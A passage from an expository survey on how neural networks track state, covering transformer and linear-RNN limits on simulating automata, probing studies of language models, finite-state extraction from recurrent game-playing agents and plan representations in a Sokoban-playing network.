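| After round 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After round 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After round 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last row lists the states that the two-state parity machine would pass through.

This procedure is an *associative scan*. It works for any finite state machine if the network combines updates rather than states. Each symbol defines an update, which is a rule that gives the next state for every current state. The network can group successive updates in any way as long as it keeps their order. For example, in the parity counter with a reset symbol R, the input 1, R, 1, 0 stands for "flip", "set to even", "flip" and "leave unchanged". The first two updates combine into "set to even" and the last two into "flip". Combining these results gives "set to odd", whatever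 the starting state.

The intermediate results are therefore combined updates, not states. "Flip" is compatible with both *even* and *odd*, so someone looking for the current state in a middle layer may not find it. The scan also needs more space than a recurrent network, because a combined update generally has to list the resulting state for every possible starting state. For a machine with a million states, this list has a million entries, whereas the current state alone fits into 20 bits.

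### Shortcuts and where they break

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, call a solution a *shortcut* if its depth grows more slowly than the length T of the input. They proved that the following depths are enough:

| Machine | Depth of the transformer | Width of its feedforward layers |
|---|---|---|
| any machine with m states | proportional to log T | proportional to m² |
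| any *solvable* machine with m states | at most of the order m² log m, whatever T is | grows with T and extremely fast with m |
| a walk along n cells with a wall at each end | 2 | proportional to T |
| parity | 1 | proportional to T |

A solvable machine is one that a Krohn–Rhodes cascade of counters and flip-flops can simulate. To track position in the walk, the network finds the most recent visit to a wall and adds up the moves since then. In a trained network, Liu and colleagues saw attention heads that picked out wall visits.

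In the one-layer solution for parity, an attention head gives equal weight to all positions, so its output is the share of ones. The feedforward step turns this share into a parity, so its output must switch between 0 and 1 with each additional one, up to T. Consecutive counts give shares that differ by only 1/T, so the network needs more precise numbers as the input grows, and at a fixed precision the construction eventually fails. Bergsträßer and colleagues note that fixed-precision transformers recognise only some of the languages that finite state machines recognise, while fixed-precision recurrent networks can recognise all of them.

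A transformer of fixed depth very probably cannot simulate machines that are not solvable, such as one that tracks the order of five objects as they change places, on inputs of every length. Liu and colleagues show that a transformer of fixed depth and reasonable width could do this task at every length only if two classes of problems, TC⁰ and NC¹, were the same. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with threshold gates, and NC¹ contains those that circuits of logarithmic depth can solve with ordinary gates. Most theorists believe that the classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

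These results concern what a transformer's weights could compute. To test what transformers learn in practice, Liu and colleagues trained models with 1 to 16 layers on 19 machines, using sequences of 100 symbols. The best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences for every machine, including the one for five objects. Training used at most a million sequences, far too few to memorise the task. More complex machines required more layers, and training was unstable, with some runs losing accuracy as training continued.

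The transformers did worse on data unlike their training data. Their accuracy on parity fell when the share of ones moved away from one half, and it dropped sharply on sequences longer than those in training. An LSTM stayed at 100% in both tests. Liu and colleagues suspect that the transformers count the ones and then convert the count to parity. Only about one in two billion random 100-bit sequences contains 80 or more ones, so the feedforward layers never learn to convert such a count. The parity machine ends in the same state after 50 ones as after 80, but a network that relies on the count can treat them differently.

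### Two mechanisms in trained language models

The associative scan is a theoretical construction, and a trained model might do something else. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models, mainly a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, to output the current order of three or five objects after each rearrangement in a sequence of 100. Three objects have six possible orders, and five have 120.

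Li and colleagues first worked out how well a linear probe would read the current state from each layer under different algorithms. If the model updated the state one rearrangement at a time, the probe would improve by equal steps from layer to layer. If the model used an associative scan, the number of positions the probe gets right would double with each layer, because layer l covers the last 2^l rearrangements. If the model used a fixed-depth solution, the probe would reach full accuracy at all positions by the same layer.

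They also used patching. They changed the first rearrangement of a sequence, then ran the model on the changed sequence while restoring the original vectors at one layer for all positions up to some point. If the original answer comes back, the restored positions still held the relevant information about the first rearrangement. In a scan, this information moves right over ever greater distances, so the restored part must be longer in higher layers to have any effect.

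The results of both tests suggested a scan, and Li and colleagues found no evidence of step-by-step updating. They also found no fixed-depth solution, even for three objects, where one exists. Some models used a plain scan, while others first computed the parity of the current order (whether an odd or even number of swaps leads to it) and then found the rest with a scan.

In the parity-first models, a probe could read the parity from early layers, and some early attention heads attended to the odd rearrangements, which is necessary for counting them. In the plain-scan models, a linear probe could read the parity only at the last layer or not at all. Patching also distinguished the parity-first models. Restoring the early positions in their middle layers brought back everything about the original answer except its parity, because the last position had already received the changed sequence's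 parity in an earlier layer.

For three objects, the parity-first models stored the six states at the corners of a triangular prism. One direction encoded the parity, and the perpendicular directions encoded which of three clusters the ordering belonged to. This is a factored code for a state whose parts form a cascade, because the parity can update alone but the cluster's update depends on the parity.

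The parity-first method usually did worse than the plain scan. On sequences longer than those in training, parity-first models began to get the order wrong while still getting the parity right. Plain-scan models began to get both wrong at the same length, which was generally longer. Accuracy in both groups fell steeply not far beyond the training length, so neither had learned a machine that works for inputs of any length.

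Small differences in training determined which of the two algorithms a model learned, and the order of the training data alone could change the outcome. GPT-2 models split about evenly, while Pythia models tended to learn the plain scan if they had already trained on ordinary text and the parity-first method if they had not. Training models on parity alone first made them learn the parity-first method. Li and colleagues note that their tests give necessary but not sufficient signs of each algorithm, so the real mechanisms may be messier.

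### Linear recurrences

Recurrent networks do carry a hidden vector, but they are slow to train on long texts because each step has to wait for the one before. Linear recurrent models, which include *state-space models* such as S4 and Mamba, keep the hidden vector and simplify the update. With a single hidden number it is

h_t = a(x_t) h_{t−1} + b(x_t)

Applying the update h → a₁h + b₁ and then h → a₂h + b₂ turns h into a₂a₁h + (a₂b₁ + b₂), which is another update of the same form. An associative scan can therefore compute the hidden values for a whole sequence of length T in about log T rounds. With a tanh around each update, the combined update would no longer have this simple form.

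The restriction limits what the network can compute, even for parity. Suppose the network stores *even* as the number p and *odd* as a different number q. An input of 1 must swap them, so ap + b = q and aq + b = p. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives a(p − q) = −(p − q), so a(1) = −1. With p = 0 and q = 1, the rule is h_t = 1 − h_{t−1} after a 1 and h_t = h_{t−1} after a 0. The input 1, 0, 1, 1 then gives the correct parities, 1, 1, 0, 1.

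In Mamba, a is the exponential of a negative number, so it always lies between 0 and 1. On a long run of ones, h moves steadily towards b/(1 − a) and never alternates. With a = 0.5 and b = 1, h takes the values 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, and in 32-bit arithmetic it is exactly 2 from the 25th one onwards. No output function can read the parity from a number that has stopped changing, and using several numbers for each state does not solve this. With a = 1, h can count the ones, but only up to the limit set by the precision of the arithmetic.

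*Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) proved this limit for hidden vectors of any size and any fixed number of layers. It extended a result by Sarrof and colleagues (2024) for models in which each hidden number has its own factor. In the general case, a(x) is a matrix, and its *eigenvalues* are the factors by which it stretches certain directions. At finite precision, a model can compute parity for inputs of every length only if at least one layer has a negative or complex eigenvalue. The factor must also depend on the input, because if a were −1 for every symbol, a 0 would flip the state just as a 1 does. *Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs* (2025) discusses both requirements and reports that existing state-space models typically lack one or the other.

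The simplest remedy is to let the factors range from −1 to 1. Grazzi and colleagues trained such a model to compute parity on sequences of up to 40 bits and tested it on sequences of up to 256 bits. It scored perfectly, while the version limited to factors between 0 and 1 did no better than guessing.

Negative factors are not enough for every machine. Counting modulo 3 needs an update that returns to its starting point after three steps, such as a rotation by 120 degrees, and tracking objects needs updates that exchange entries of the hidden vector. A model called DeltaNet uses matrices of the form

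A = I − βkkᵀ

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and k is a vector of length 1. The matrix multiplies the part of the hidden vector that lies along k by 1 − β and leaves the rest alone. The original model keeps β between 0 and 1, so it can only shrink that part. With β = 2, the matrix is a reflection. For k = (1, −1)/√2, this reflection turns (p, q) into (q, p), an exact swap. With β = 1 both entries would become their average, and the order would be lost.

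Two successive reflections make a rotation, and a series of swaps can produce any rearrangement. Grazzi and colleagues prove that models whose matrices are products of enough such factors can recognise every language that a finite state machine can. They also trained modified versions of Mamba and DeltaNet, with up to 1.3 billion parameters, on ordinary text. These models predicted text about as well as the originals, and the modified DeltaNet was better on code and mathematics.

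A fixed number of layers imposes a separate limit. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) proved in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that fixed-depth S4 and Mamba models stay within TC⁰, even if the precision of their numbers grows slowly with the input length. They therefore can't track five objects through arbitrarily many rearrangements, again assuming that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. S4 multiplies by the same matrix at every step, so the product is a power of that matrix. Mamba's matrices are diagonal, so each hidden number has its own separate product. Fixed-depth circuits can compute both kinds of product. Matrices that mix the hidden numbers and change with the input remove this limit, but allowing negative factors in a diagonal matrix doesn't.

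Merrill and colleagues tested this on three tasks with 60 states each: addition modulo 60, even rearrangements of five objects, and a solvable task in which order also matters. A one-layer simple recurrent network and a one-layer linear model with full input-dependent matrices both learned all three. In the two tasks where order matters, transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as sequences grew, though S4 and Mamba often needed fewer than the transformer. The proof explains this growth in depth only for the rearrangement task. The other order-dependent task is in TC⁰, so either these architectures cannot express a fixed-depth solution or training does not find one.

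The paper calls the state in such models an illusion, which goes further than the proof. According to Grazzi and colleagues, Sarrof and colleagues also showed that models with factors between 0 and 1 can recognise all *star-free* languages, roughly those that need memory but no modular counting. A factor near 1 keeps a stored value, and a factor near 0 lets a new one replace it. These models have states, but with a fixed number of layers they cannot run every machine.

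### Tracking variables in code

In these experiments, the model usually receives the correct state after every step as a training label, which ordinary text does not provide. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) turns the five-object task into records of Python sessions, in which commands rearrange five variables and occasional print statements reveal some of the values. The model learns only by predicting the next token.

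Three kinds of model with 280 million parameters were trained on records of up to 64 commands: a transformer, DeltaNet with eigenvalues between 0 and 1, and DeltaNet with eigenvalues down to −1. Only the last learned to track the variables reliably, and in all five training runs it kept doing so on longer records with fewer print statements. A pretrained transformer with 600 million parameters could learn to follow simple swaps when print statements were frequent, but lost this ability as they became rarer.

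Siems and colleagues then looked for the part of DeltaNet that did the tracking. A single head in layer 12 consistently set β close to 2, the value that gives a reflection. When they scaled β down in one head of that layer at a time, accuracy fell only when they changed this head. This is causal evidence of where the network updates the state, but it does not show how the network encodes the variables.

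Someone reading real code often cannot tell exactly what happened when it ran. If a program swaps two variables only when a random number is below 0.5, the reader has to track the probability of each possible order. When a print statement rules out some orders, the probabilities of the rest must be rescaled. A linear update cannot do this because the scaling factor depends on the hidden vector. A linear model can carry the unscaled numbers forward and rescale them in the output layer, but they may become arbitrarily small.

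Siems and colleagues give an example with three states. An update moves half the probability of states 2 and 3 to state 1, and then an observation rules out state 1:

| Event | Correct belief | Unscaled numbers |
|---|---|---|
| start | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 |
| uncertain update | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 |
| state 1 ruled out | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1/4, 1/4 |
| uncertain update | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/8, 1/8 |
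| state 1 ruled out | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1/8, 1/8 |

Each cycle halves the unscaled numbers, so after about 150 cycles they round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. A non-linear recurrent network can avoid this by rescaling them every cycle.

A linear model could instead store a separate probability for each variable and value, and set it to 1 whenever a print statement confirms that value. This works if the program regularly prints all the variables, but if it keeps printing the same one, the probabilities for the others still decay. An observation that reveals the complete state also solves the problem, because the model can then overwrite every probability. The argument that linear models do worse here rests on constructed sequences and on these two ways of storing the belief, not on a measured comparison of trained models.

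### Testing whether implied states are consistent

A model can predict well without distinguishing the right states. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 disks high, a model that picks a column at random, regardless of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

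Vafa and colleagues therefore apply the definition of a state to the model's own outputs. Their *compression* test takes two histories that lead to the same true state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The *distinction* test takes two histories that lead to different states and checks whether the model finds the continuations that are possible after one but not the other. A language model gives every token some probability, so a continuation counts as allowed only if the model gives each of its tokens a probability above a chosen threshold.

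Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on directions from taxi rides in Manhattan, where the true state is one of 4,580 intersections. Nearly all the turns the models predicted were legal, and the models' internal vectors appeared to encode the current location. But the two tests showed that the models were far from having the correct map. A street map reconstructed from one model's outputs contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. The models often found the shortest route, but their route planning broke down when they had to take detours. The researchers report similar inconsistencies for the board game Othello and for logic puzzles.

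A probe can thus recover the taxi's correct location from a model whose outputs still depend on how the taxi got there. Proving that a model has no such faults is infeasible in general. Bergsträßer and colleagues show that deciding whether two fixed-precision transformers recognise the same language can take doubly exponential time, so in practice one has to test samples of histories.

Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, use a simpler check. They asked Google's Gemini 3 (Fast) to think of a number from 1 to 100 and answer guesses. It replied that the number was lower than 60, lower than 41 and higher than 70, which no number satisfies. A model can play this game without choosing a number, but it must at least track the range its answers have left open. This single conversation doesn't measure how often the model fails, and they note that other models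 may have been trained to avoid this particular mistake. They also cite Baldelli and colleagues (2026), who studied the same weakness formally.

### Carrying state forward in words or vectors

Mozer and colleagues trace such failures to the one-way flow of information through the layers, which prevents lower layers at later positions from using a state in a high layer. Their example comes from a study by Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2025) of Google's nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. In a story about a fishing trip, the vector for "bank" was ambiguous in the lower layers and meant a river bank only in the higher ones. When a later question asked about a cash machine, the lower layers could use only the ambiguous version, and the model could answer as if the story were about a financial bank. Newer models make this mistake much less often.

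The depth limit matters more for some tasks than others. Mozer and colleagues accept that about log n layers are enough to run a finite state machine on n symbols, so 30 layers could in principle handle a billion symbols. But although suitable weights exist, training may not find them, and the models of Li and colleagues failed on inputs not much longer than those they were trained on. The scan also becomes very wide when a state has many possible values and irregular updates. However, a transformer can often look up an earlier part of its input instead of tracking state, and it can update separate parts of a state independently.

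Writing out intermediate steps removes the depth limit. Each token the model produces enters the first layer at the next position, so the result of a high layer reaches the lowest one. For parity, the model can write the current parity after each bit, so each step combines one written value with one new bit, however long the input is. Liu and colleagues trained transformers to write the states this way, with a built-in preference for recent positions, and these models kept perfect accuracy on longer sequences and on sequences with unusual numbers of ones.

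The written text then serves as the state in place of a hidden vector, and tokens encode it. With a vocabulary of 50,000, one token can hold at most about 16 bits, so a larger state needs several tokens. Choosing a token also removes small errors, as rounding does, but a wrong token remains in the text, where later steps can use it. Writing a state down doesn't guarantee that the model uses it. In another number game, Gemini 3 Thinking chose 42 in its written reasoning and then answered "lower" when the user guessed 42. Mozer and colleagues also consider it wasteful to use computation and text on facts that people track without effort.

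*Latent reasoning* feeds a vector back into the model instead of a token. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits. Latent reasoning skips the rounding involved in choosing a token, so small errors can build up unless the update corrects them, as an attractor does. *Looped* models apply the same layers several times to the same input, which adds depth. Mozer and colleagues argue that looping alone cannot carry a state forward indefinitely, because each new state needs a later pass through the loop than the one before. To carry a state forward without limit, a model has to send results from high layers at one position to low layers at the next, and then it can no longer train on all positions at once. Mozer and colleagues also report that only some latent-reasoning models can track state.

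A person can read a written state directly, but a continuous one has to be decoded. Recent work on the internal vectors of ordinary transformers and linear models shows that decoding can work but can also fail. Lepori and colleagues used Patchscopes, a method for inspecting hidden vectors, to follow the meaning of "bank" through the layers and see when the model settled on one meaning. For long sequences, however, Li and colleagues' probes could not read the state from the early and middle layers, where a scan holds combined updates instead. Similarly, in latent reasoning, a decoder trained to find the current state might fail on a vector from which the model can still compute that state.

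## What recurrent agents keep in memory

An agent that plays a game or controls a robot receives an observation at each step, updates its memory and chooses an action. If it has finitely many memory states and follows fixed rules, it is a finite state machine that reads observations and outputs actions. Such an agent can carry out a behaviour exactly when the behaviour meets three conditions:

- It gives one action for each observation.
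- No action depends on observations that arrive later.
- The observation histories fall into finitely many classes in Nerode's sense.

An agent cannot press a button only on the last step of a game if it gets no sign that the game is about to end, because the right action depends on whether another observation follows. An agent with finitely many states also cannot signal whenever the number of ones so far is a perfect square. The gaps between squares keep growing, so every count needs its own state.

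A task usually allows many behaviours, and the agent needs only one of them. Suppose an agent takes 20 actions, each 0 or 1, and exactly ten must be ones. There are 184,756 sequences that qualify, and a machine that checks whether any given sequence is one of them has to count the ones. An agent that alternates between 0 and 1 needs only two states. A small machine extracted from an agent therefore describes the solution the agent uses, which may be much simpler than the task.

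The number of states also measures only the memory inside the agent. An agent that can leave marks in its surroundings and read them later has additional memory. With unlimited room for marks, an agent with finitely many states can compute anything that a computer with unlimited memory can.

### Making a trained agent's memory discrete

An agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) converted trained recurrent policies into Moore machines. Their networks compute a list of features from each observation, use it to update the hidden vector, and then use that vector to choose an action. The features and the hidden vector are both continuous, so the method has to make them discrete.

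It starts by recording features and hidden vectors while the agent plays, and then trains one *autoencoder* on each. An autoencoder is a network that passes its input through a middle layer, often a narrow one, and tries to reconstruct the input on the other side. In this case each unit in the middle layer can only output −1, 0 or 1. Before rounding, the unit applies the function

φ(x) = 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x)

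This curve is flat around zero as well as at both ends, which makes it easier for a unit to settle on 0. For example, φ(0.3) is 0.08, while tanh(0.3) is 0.29. The rounding step has a slope of zero almost everywhere and would block gradient descent, so training computes the gradients as if that step were absent.

Koul and colleagues then insert the autoencoders into the policy, one between the features and the recurrent layer and the other between the hidden vector and the next update. Perfect reconstruction would leave the agent's behavior unchanged, but the autoencoders make small errors. The whole network therefore sometimes needs *fine-tuning*, which is further training to match the original policy's probabilities for each action. This was more stable than training it to copy only the chosen actions. Training a network with discrete memory from scratch did not produce a good policy on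 Atari video games.

Finally, the modified agent plays again. Every combination of middle-layer values that occurs becomes a state or an observation symbol, and a table records which state followed each state-symbol pair. A minimization algorithm merges equivalent states, and symbols that always have the same effect also merge.

Koul and colleagues tested the method on Mode Counter, a family of small environments with a known minimal machine. The environment is in one of four modes, and the agent earns its reward only if it names the current mode correctly at every step. Each observation is a number between 0 and 1. When the observation is informative, the quarter of the range it falls in gives the mode. Otherwise it is random.

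| Version | What the agent has to use | States before minimization | States after | Observation symbols after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amnesia | the current observation | 6–7 | 4 | 4 |
| Blind | a memorised sequence of modes | up to 13 | 10 | 1 |
| Tracker | the observation at the start of each mode, then memory | 23–91 | 10 | 4 |

The transition table shows whether the agent's policy uses its memory and its observations. If all the rows are the same, the next state depends only on the observation, so the policy does not use its memory. The policy does not use its observations if all the columns are the same, because the next state then depends only on the current state. In that case the columns merge into a single symbol, as they did for Blind.

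With only four units in each middle layer, the Tracker agent scored 98%, but its machine kept 50 states after minimization instead of ten. The same thing happened on the fifth Tomita language, where an autoencoder with eight units gave 96% accuracy and 115 states, while one with 16 units gave the correct four. A few irregular errors can add many states, because the minimal machine has to reproduce each error too.

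### Atari policies

Nobody knew the right machines for the six Atari games in advance. Each agent took the screen as input and had 32 recurrent units. The ranges below cover four combinations of autoencoder sizes.

| Game | States before | States after | Symbols after | Original score | Score of the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 373–383 | 3–4 | 10–12 | 21 | 21 |
| Freeway | 1 | 1 | 1 | 21 | 21 |
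| Bowling | 26–49 | 24–33 | 1 | 60 | 60 |
| Boxing | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 | 79–119 | 100 | 97–100 |
| Breakout | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 | 27–30 | 773 | 377–423 |
| Space Invaders | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 | 27–35 | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 |

The smallest machine for Pong plays perfectly with three states, one per action, and ten observation symbols. Each symbol leads to the same state regardless of the previous state, so the machine uses no memory. The policies for Freeway and Bowling ignore the screen. In Freeway the agent always moves up, and in Bowling it plays a fixed opening and then repeats a loop of actions, which Koul and colleagues say is hard to notice by watching it play.

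A discrete copy of a policy can lose a rare but important distinction, as happened in Breakout. After clearing the first board, the player has to press the fire button to continue. The original policy does this, but the discrete version waits until time runs out. The autoencoders were trained on few examples of that moment and reconstructed it poorly.

The result for Pong also depends on how minimization treats blank cells in the transition table. A machine with 373 states and 372 symbols has nearly 139,000 possible state-symbol pairs, but the agent encounters only a small fraction of them because the game is deterministic. The algorithm that Koul and colleagues cite is designed for tables with blank cells and can fill them in whatever way lets it merge the most states.

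Minimization can produce a machine that uses different information from the original agent. Suppose a game always shows the symbols p, q, r and s in that order, and the right actions are left, right, right and left. One agent counts the steps and never looks at the screen. Its table has four states and 16 cells, but play fills only four of them. Minimization can turn this into a two-state machine in which p and s lead to "left" while q and r lead to "right". This machine uses only observations, whereas the original agent used only memory, but they play identically unless the symbols appear in a different order.

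### What minimization can hide

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, report results that fit this example. They call a state a *decision point* if the next state depends on the observation. One of their Boxing machines had 1,274 states and no decision points, so the agent was playing a fixed sequence. The minimal version had 19 states, all of them decision points. Minimizing one of their two Pong machines raised its number of decision points from zero to three. Someone who saw only the minimal machines would wrongly conclude that these agents constantly react to the screen.

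Their main criticism is that minimization merges moments that a person would regard as different, which makes it hard to say what the resulting state is for. In Pong, several very different frames lead to the same state because minimization merges states based only on which actions follow.

Danesh and colleagues therefore start from the full machine and simplify only its diagram. They replace each unbranched chain of states with a single arrow, unroll loops that the agent passes through only once per visit, combine parallel arrows, and hide the steps before the game responds to any action. The simplified diagram contains mostly decision points. One Pong machine with 384 states had two decision points, and a Bowling machine with 630 had five.

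To find out what a decision depends on, they compare two screens, o₁ and o₂, that lead to different branches. Their method assigns each pixel i a share S_i of the difference in a feature f, measured just before rounding, so that

Σ S_i = f(o₁) − f(o₂)

In one Pong machine, the agent entered a decision point once per round and then followed one of three loops. The two screens were almost identical, but the ball starts in a slightly different place in odd and even rounds, and this difference decided the branch. The pixels with the largest shares were around the ball and the tips of the paddles, so the choice could be mistaken for sensible strategy.

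*Functional pruning* tests whether such a branch affects the agent's score. It removes the branches of a decision point one at a time, starting with the least used, and sends the agent down the most frequent branch instead. If the score falls by more than a set tolerance, the method restores the branch. In all seven Atari games, pruning removed every decision point without lowering the score, which left agents that play a fixed sequence of actions.

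Because the pruned machine is a different policy from the original, the test shows only that success in these games doesn't require looking at the screen, not that the original network ignores it. No deterministic game requires looking, because repeating the actions of one successful run always succeeds again. Danesh and colleagues accept this, but note that people had taken the networks' sensitivity to the ball as a sign of strategy.

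Observations mattered more in control tasks with random elements. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the pruned machine had two decision points and achieved the full score of 500. The agent pushes left until the pole's velocity passes a threshold, then pushes right until the pole's velocity and angle trigger a switch back to left. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, pruning kept 184 of 195 decision points in one machine and 230 of 249 in another. These machines still had over 1,300 states each, and nobody found a concise description of them.

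Minimizing the Lunar Lander machines also lowered their average scores, from 180 to 165 and from 205 to 147. An exactly equivalent machine would have scored the same, apart from chance variation. The drop may come from blank cells that the agent reached only in later games. When the Atari games included randomness, different runs shared so few states that the diagrams became unreadable. Danesh and colleagues could not tell whether their method had failed or the policies really were large collections of memorised sequences.

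### Agents whose memory holds a plan

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The whole board is visible and nothing happens at random, so a perfect player could find a best move from the current board alone, without memory. An agent that can do only a little computation per move can still use memory to keep a plan and improve it.

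Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a recurrent network for such tasks in 2019. It has three recurrent layers, which it runs three times before each move. Each layer holds a list of 32 numbers for every square of the board. The numbers at the same position in every list form a *channel*, which is like a map of the board. The network learns from rewards alone, without a built-in model of the game.

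Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan in this memory. For each square, they tried to predict the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it and the direction from which the agent would next enter it. Each answer could be one of four directions or "never". A linear probe given only one layer's 32 numbers for that square predicted both far better than a probe given the board. Adding the numbers for the eight neighbouring squares hardly improved the predictions, so the network stores each part of the plan at the square it concerns.

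The probe's predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, form routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grow at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and they sometimes change when the first attempt turns out to be blocked. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five steps at the start, the probe predicted the agent's later moves more accurately, which suggests that the plan itself improved.

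They then changed the agent's plan. In levels designed with a short and a long route, they added the probe's direction for "never" along the short route and a direction arrow at the start of the long one. If the agent used these values, it should solve the level by the long route.

| What they redirected | Success, by layer | Success with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own route | 95%, 90%, 99% | 28–34% |
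| The route of a box | 56%, 73%, 81% | 4–32% |

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested similar probes on hard levels. The box probe predicted movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Changing its value produced the intended push in 49% of cases on average, or 82.5% under a looser count that required success in only one of the three alternative directions. The agent often did not follow changes that would have trapped a box. The probe for the agent's own direction also predicted well, with an F1 score of 72%, but changing its value worked in only 21% of cases even under the looser count.

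They also found that the agent sometimes walks in a circle before making a push it can't undo. During these circles, the plan changes 60% faster than at other times. When the agent returns to its starting point, it sees the same board but has a better plan, so it may act differently. It is therefore in a different state by the definition based on histories, even though it has learned nothing new about the level.

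### Reading the plan from single channels

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that the probes were unnecessary. Of the network's 96 channels, 20 each represent pushing a box in one direction. If the "right" channel is active at a square, a box on that square will go right. Ten channels do the same for the agent's movement, and 29 combine several directions. They could not identify a meaning for another 21 channels.

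To test these labels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what a channel had stored from the previous step but let the network recompute its value from the current input. Doing this to the 59 channels that hold the plan lowered the share of solved levels by 57.6 percentage points. The drop was 10.5 points for the other 37 channels, compared with 41.3 points for 37 random plan channels. Directly changing the box channels altered the agent's move as intended in 86.3% of cases, slightly more than with the box probe. For the channels that represent the agent's own movement, the figure was 53.2%, compared with 21% with the probe. They think the probes had also relied on channels that merely correlate with the plan.

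Because individual channels have meanings, the weights between them can be read as rules. Suppose a box is in column 2 and its target is in column 6 of the same row. The plan is complete when the "right" channel is active in columns 2 to 5. One set of weights copies activity from each square to the next one on its right, starting at the box. Another set copies activity to the left, starting next to the target. The two segments meet in the middle. Weaker weights connect channels for different directions, so routes can turn but tend to go straight.

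Obstacles such as walls put negative values into the channels. The same weights carry these values back along the route and erase it, which lets another route replace it. If two routes start from the same box, the channels for their first moves suppress each other until only the stronger one remains. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the weights behind this suppression, both routes stayed active.

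The network may have to store two different directions for the same square, for example if one box crosses it going up and another later crosses it going right. It has separate channels for the near and the distant future. It holds the later move in a long-term channel and transfers it to the short-term one only after the first box has passed.

If each of the 64 squares had one of five labels for box movement, there would be 5^64 possible plans, or about 5 × 10^44. That is too many to list in a table of numbered states or for an extraction method to record one by one. People can still read this memory because it is a factored code, with a separate part for each square, and its update rule is local, so each part's next value depends mostly on that square and its neighbours. The activations are continuous while competing routes develop, and become close to a discrete choice only when one route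 suppresses the others.

It is less clear whether the network *searches*, meaning that it compares several complete plans by their expected value. The 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues found no separate measure of a plan's value and concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in this way. The later study argues that the strength of a route partly serves as its value. But strength does not reflect length, even though every step reduces the agent's reward. The network usually settles on shorter routes because their two ends meet sooner. The detailed analysis covers one trained network, and the main findings also held in four others. All five have an architecture whose memory already has the shape of the board.

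The account of the weights also led to a correct prediction about larger boards. Routes on a 40-by-40 board are much longer than any in training and tend to fade before they are complete. When the weights that extend routes were multiplied by 1.4, the routes stabilised and the agent solved a level of that size.

### Memory made discrete by design

Some agents are built with discrete variables in their memory. DreamerV2, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2020, learns a *world model*, a network that predicts how a game will continue, and trains its policy on these predictions. The model describes each moment with 32 categorical variables that each take one of 32 values. Replacing them with continuous variables lowered the score in 42 of 55 Atari games, raised it in eight and made no difference in five. Hafner and colleagues suggested several reasons, including that categories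 suit sudden changes such as entering a new room, but did not establish which was right.

That experiment measured scores and did not test whether individual values have a meaning that people can name. The 32 variables, each with 32 possible values, have 32^32, or 2^160, combinations. The world model also carries a continuous hidden vector from step to step, so two moments with the same 32 values can still be different states.

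Robot controllers can use far fewer discrete states if these only have to represent the phase of a task. *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* extracts such phases from recorded demonstrations. The method clusters camera images and joint positions into symbols, and trains a recurrent network to summarise the history of symbols and actions. A version of L* then groups histories whose hidden vectors point in similar directions. This version cannot test arbitrary histories on the robot, so it answers queries only from the recorded data.

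The result is a Mealy machine with probabilistic transitions. For each state and symbol, it outputs the average action from the demonstrations, and a second neural network adds a correction. In a task of stacking toy bricks, the state for aligning a brick loops back to itself, so the robot tries again if the camera does not show the brick in the right place.

On three tasks with a real robot, this controller succeeded in 88%, 94% and 94% of attempts, compared with 59%, 76% and 65% for a general-purpose robot model with about 150 times as many parameters. These percentages match 17 attempts per task, so the estimates are rough. It is also unclear how much the state machine contributes, because the correcting network receives the camera image as well as the current state. When the demonstrations branch, the correction can determine which branch the robot takes. A language model named the states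 from typical images, so the names are plausible but untested.

Sebastián, Pfitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Robot Teams with Natural Language*, work in the opposite direction, from state machines to a network. They use a language model to turn tasks such as "find the blue flag, spot the switch, and head for the target" into state machines, then train one recurrent network with 1,024 units to run them all. The network receives the command and a stream of events, and is trained so that a small decoder can identify the current subtask from its hidden vector. Each robot carries its own copy of the network, and a separate policy turns the hidden vector into movements.

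In example runs on seven tasks, the network waited for the event the current subtask required and ignored events that belonged to other tasks. In the flag task, it stayed in "find blue flag" until a robot reported something blue. The decoder shows which step of the task the network has reached, but if the language model left out a necessary step, the network will follow the incomplete plan as reliably as a complete one.

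## State in agents built on language models

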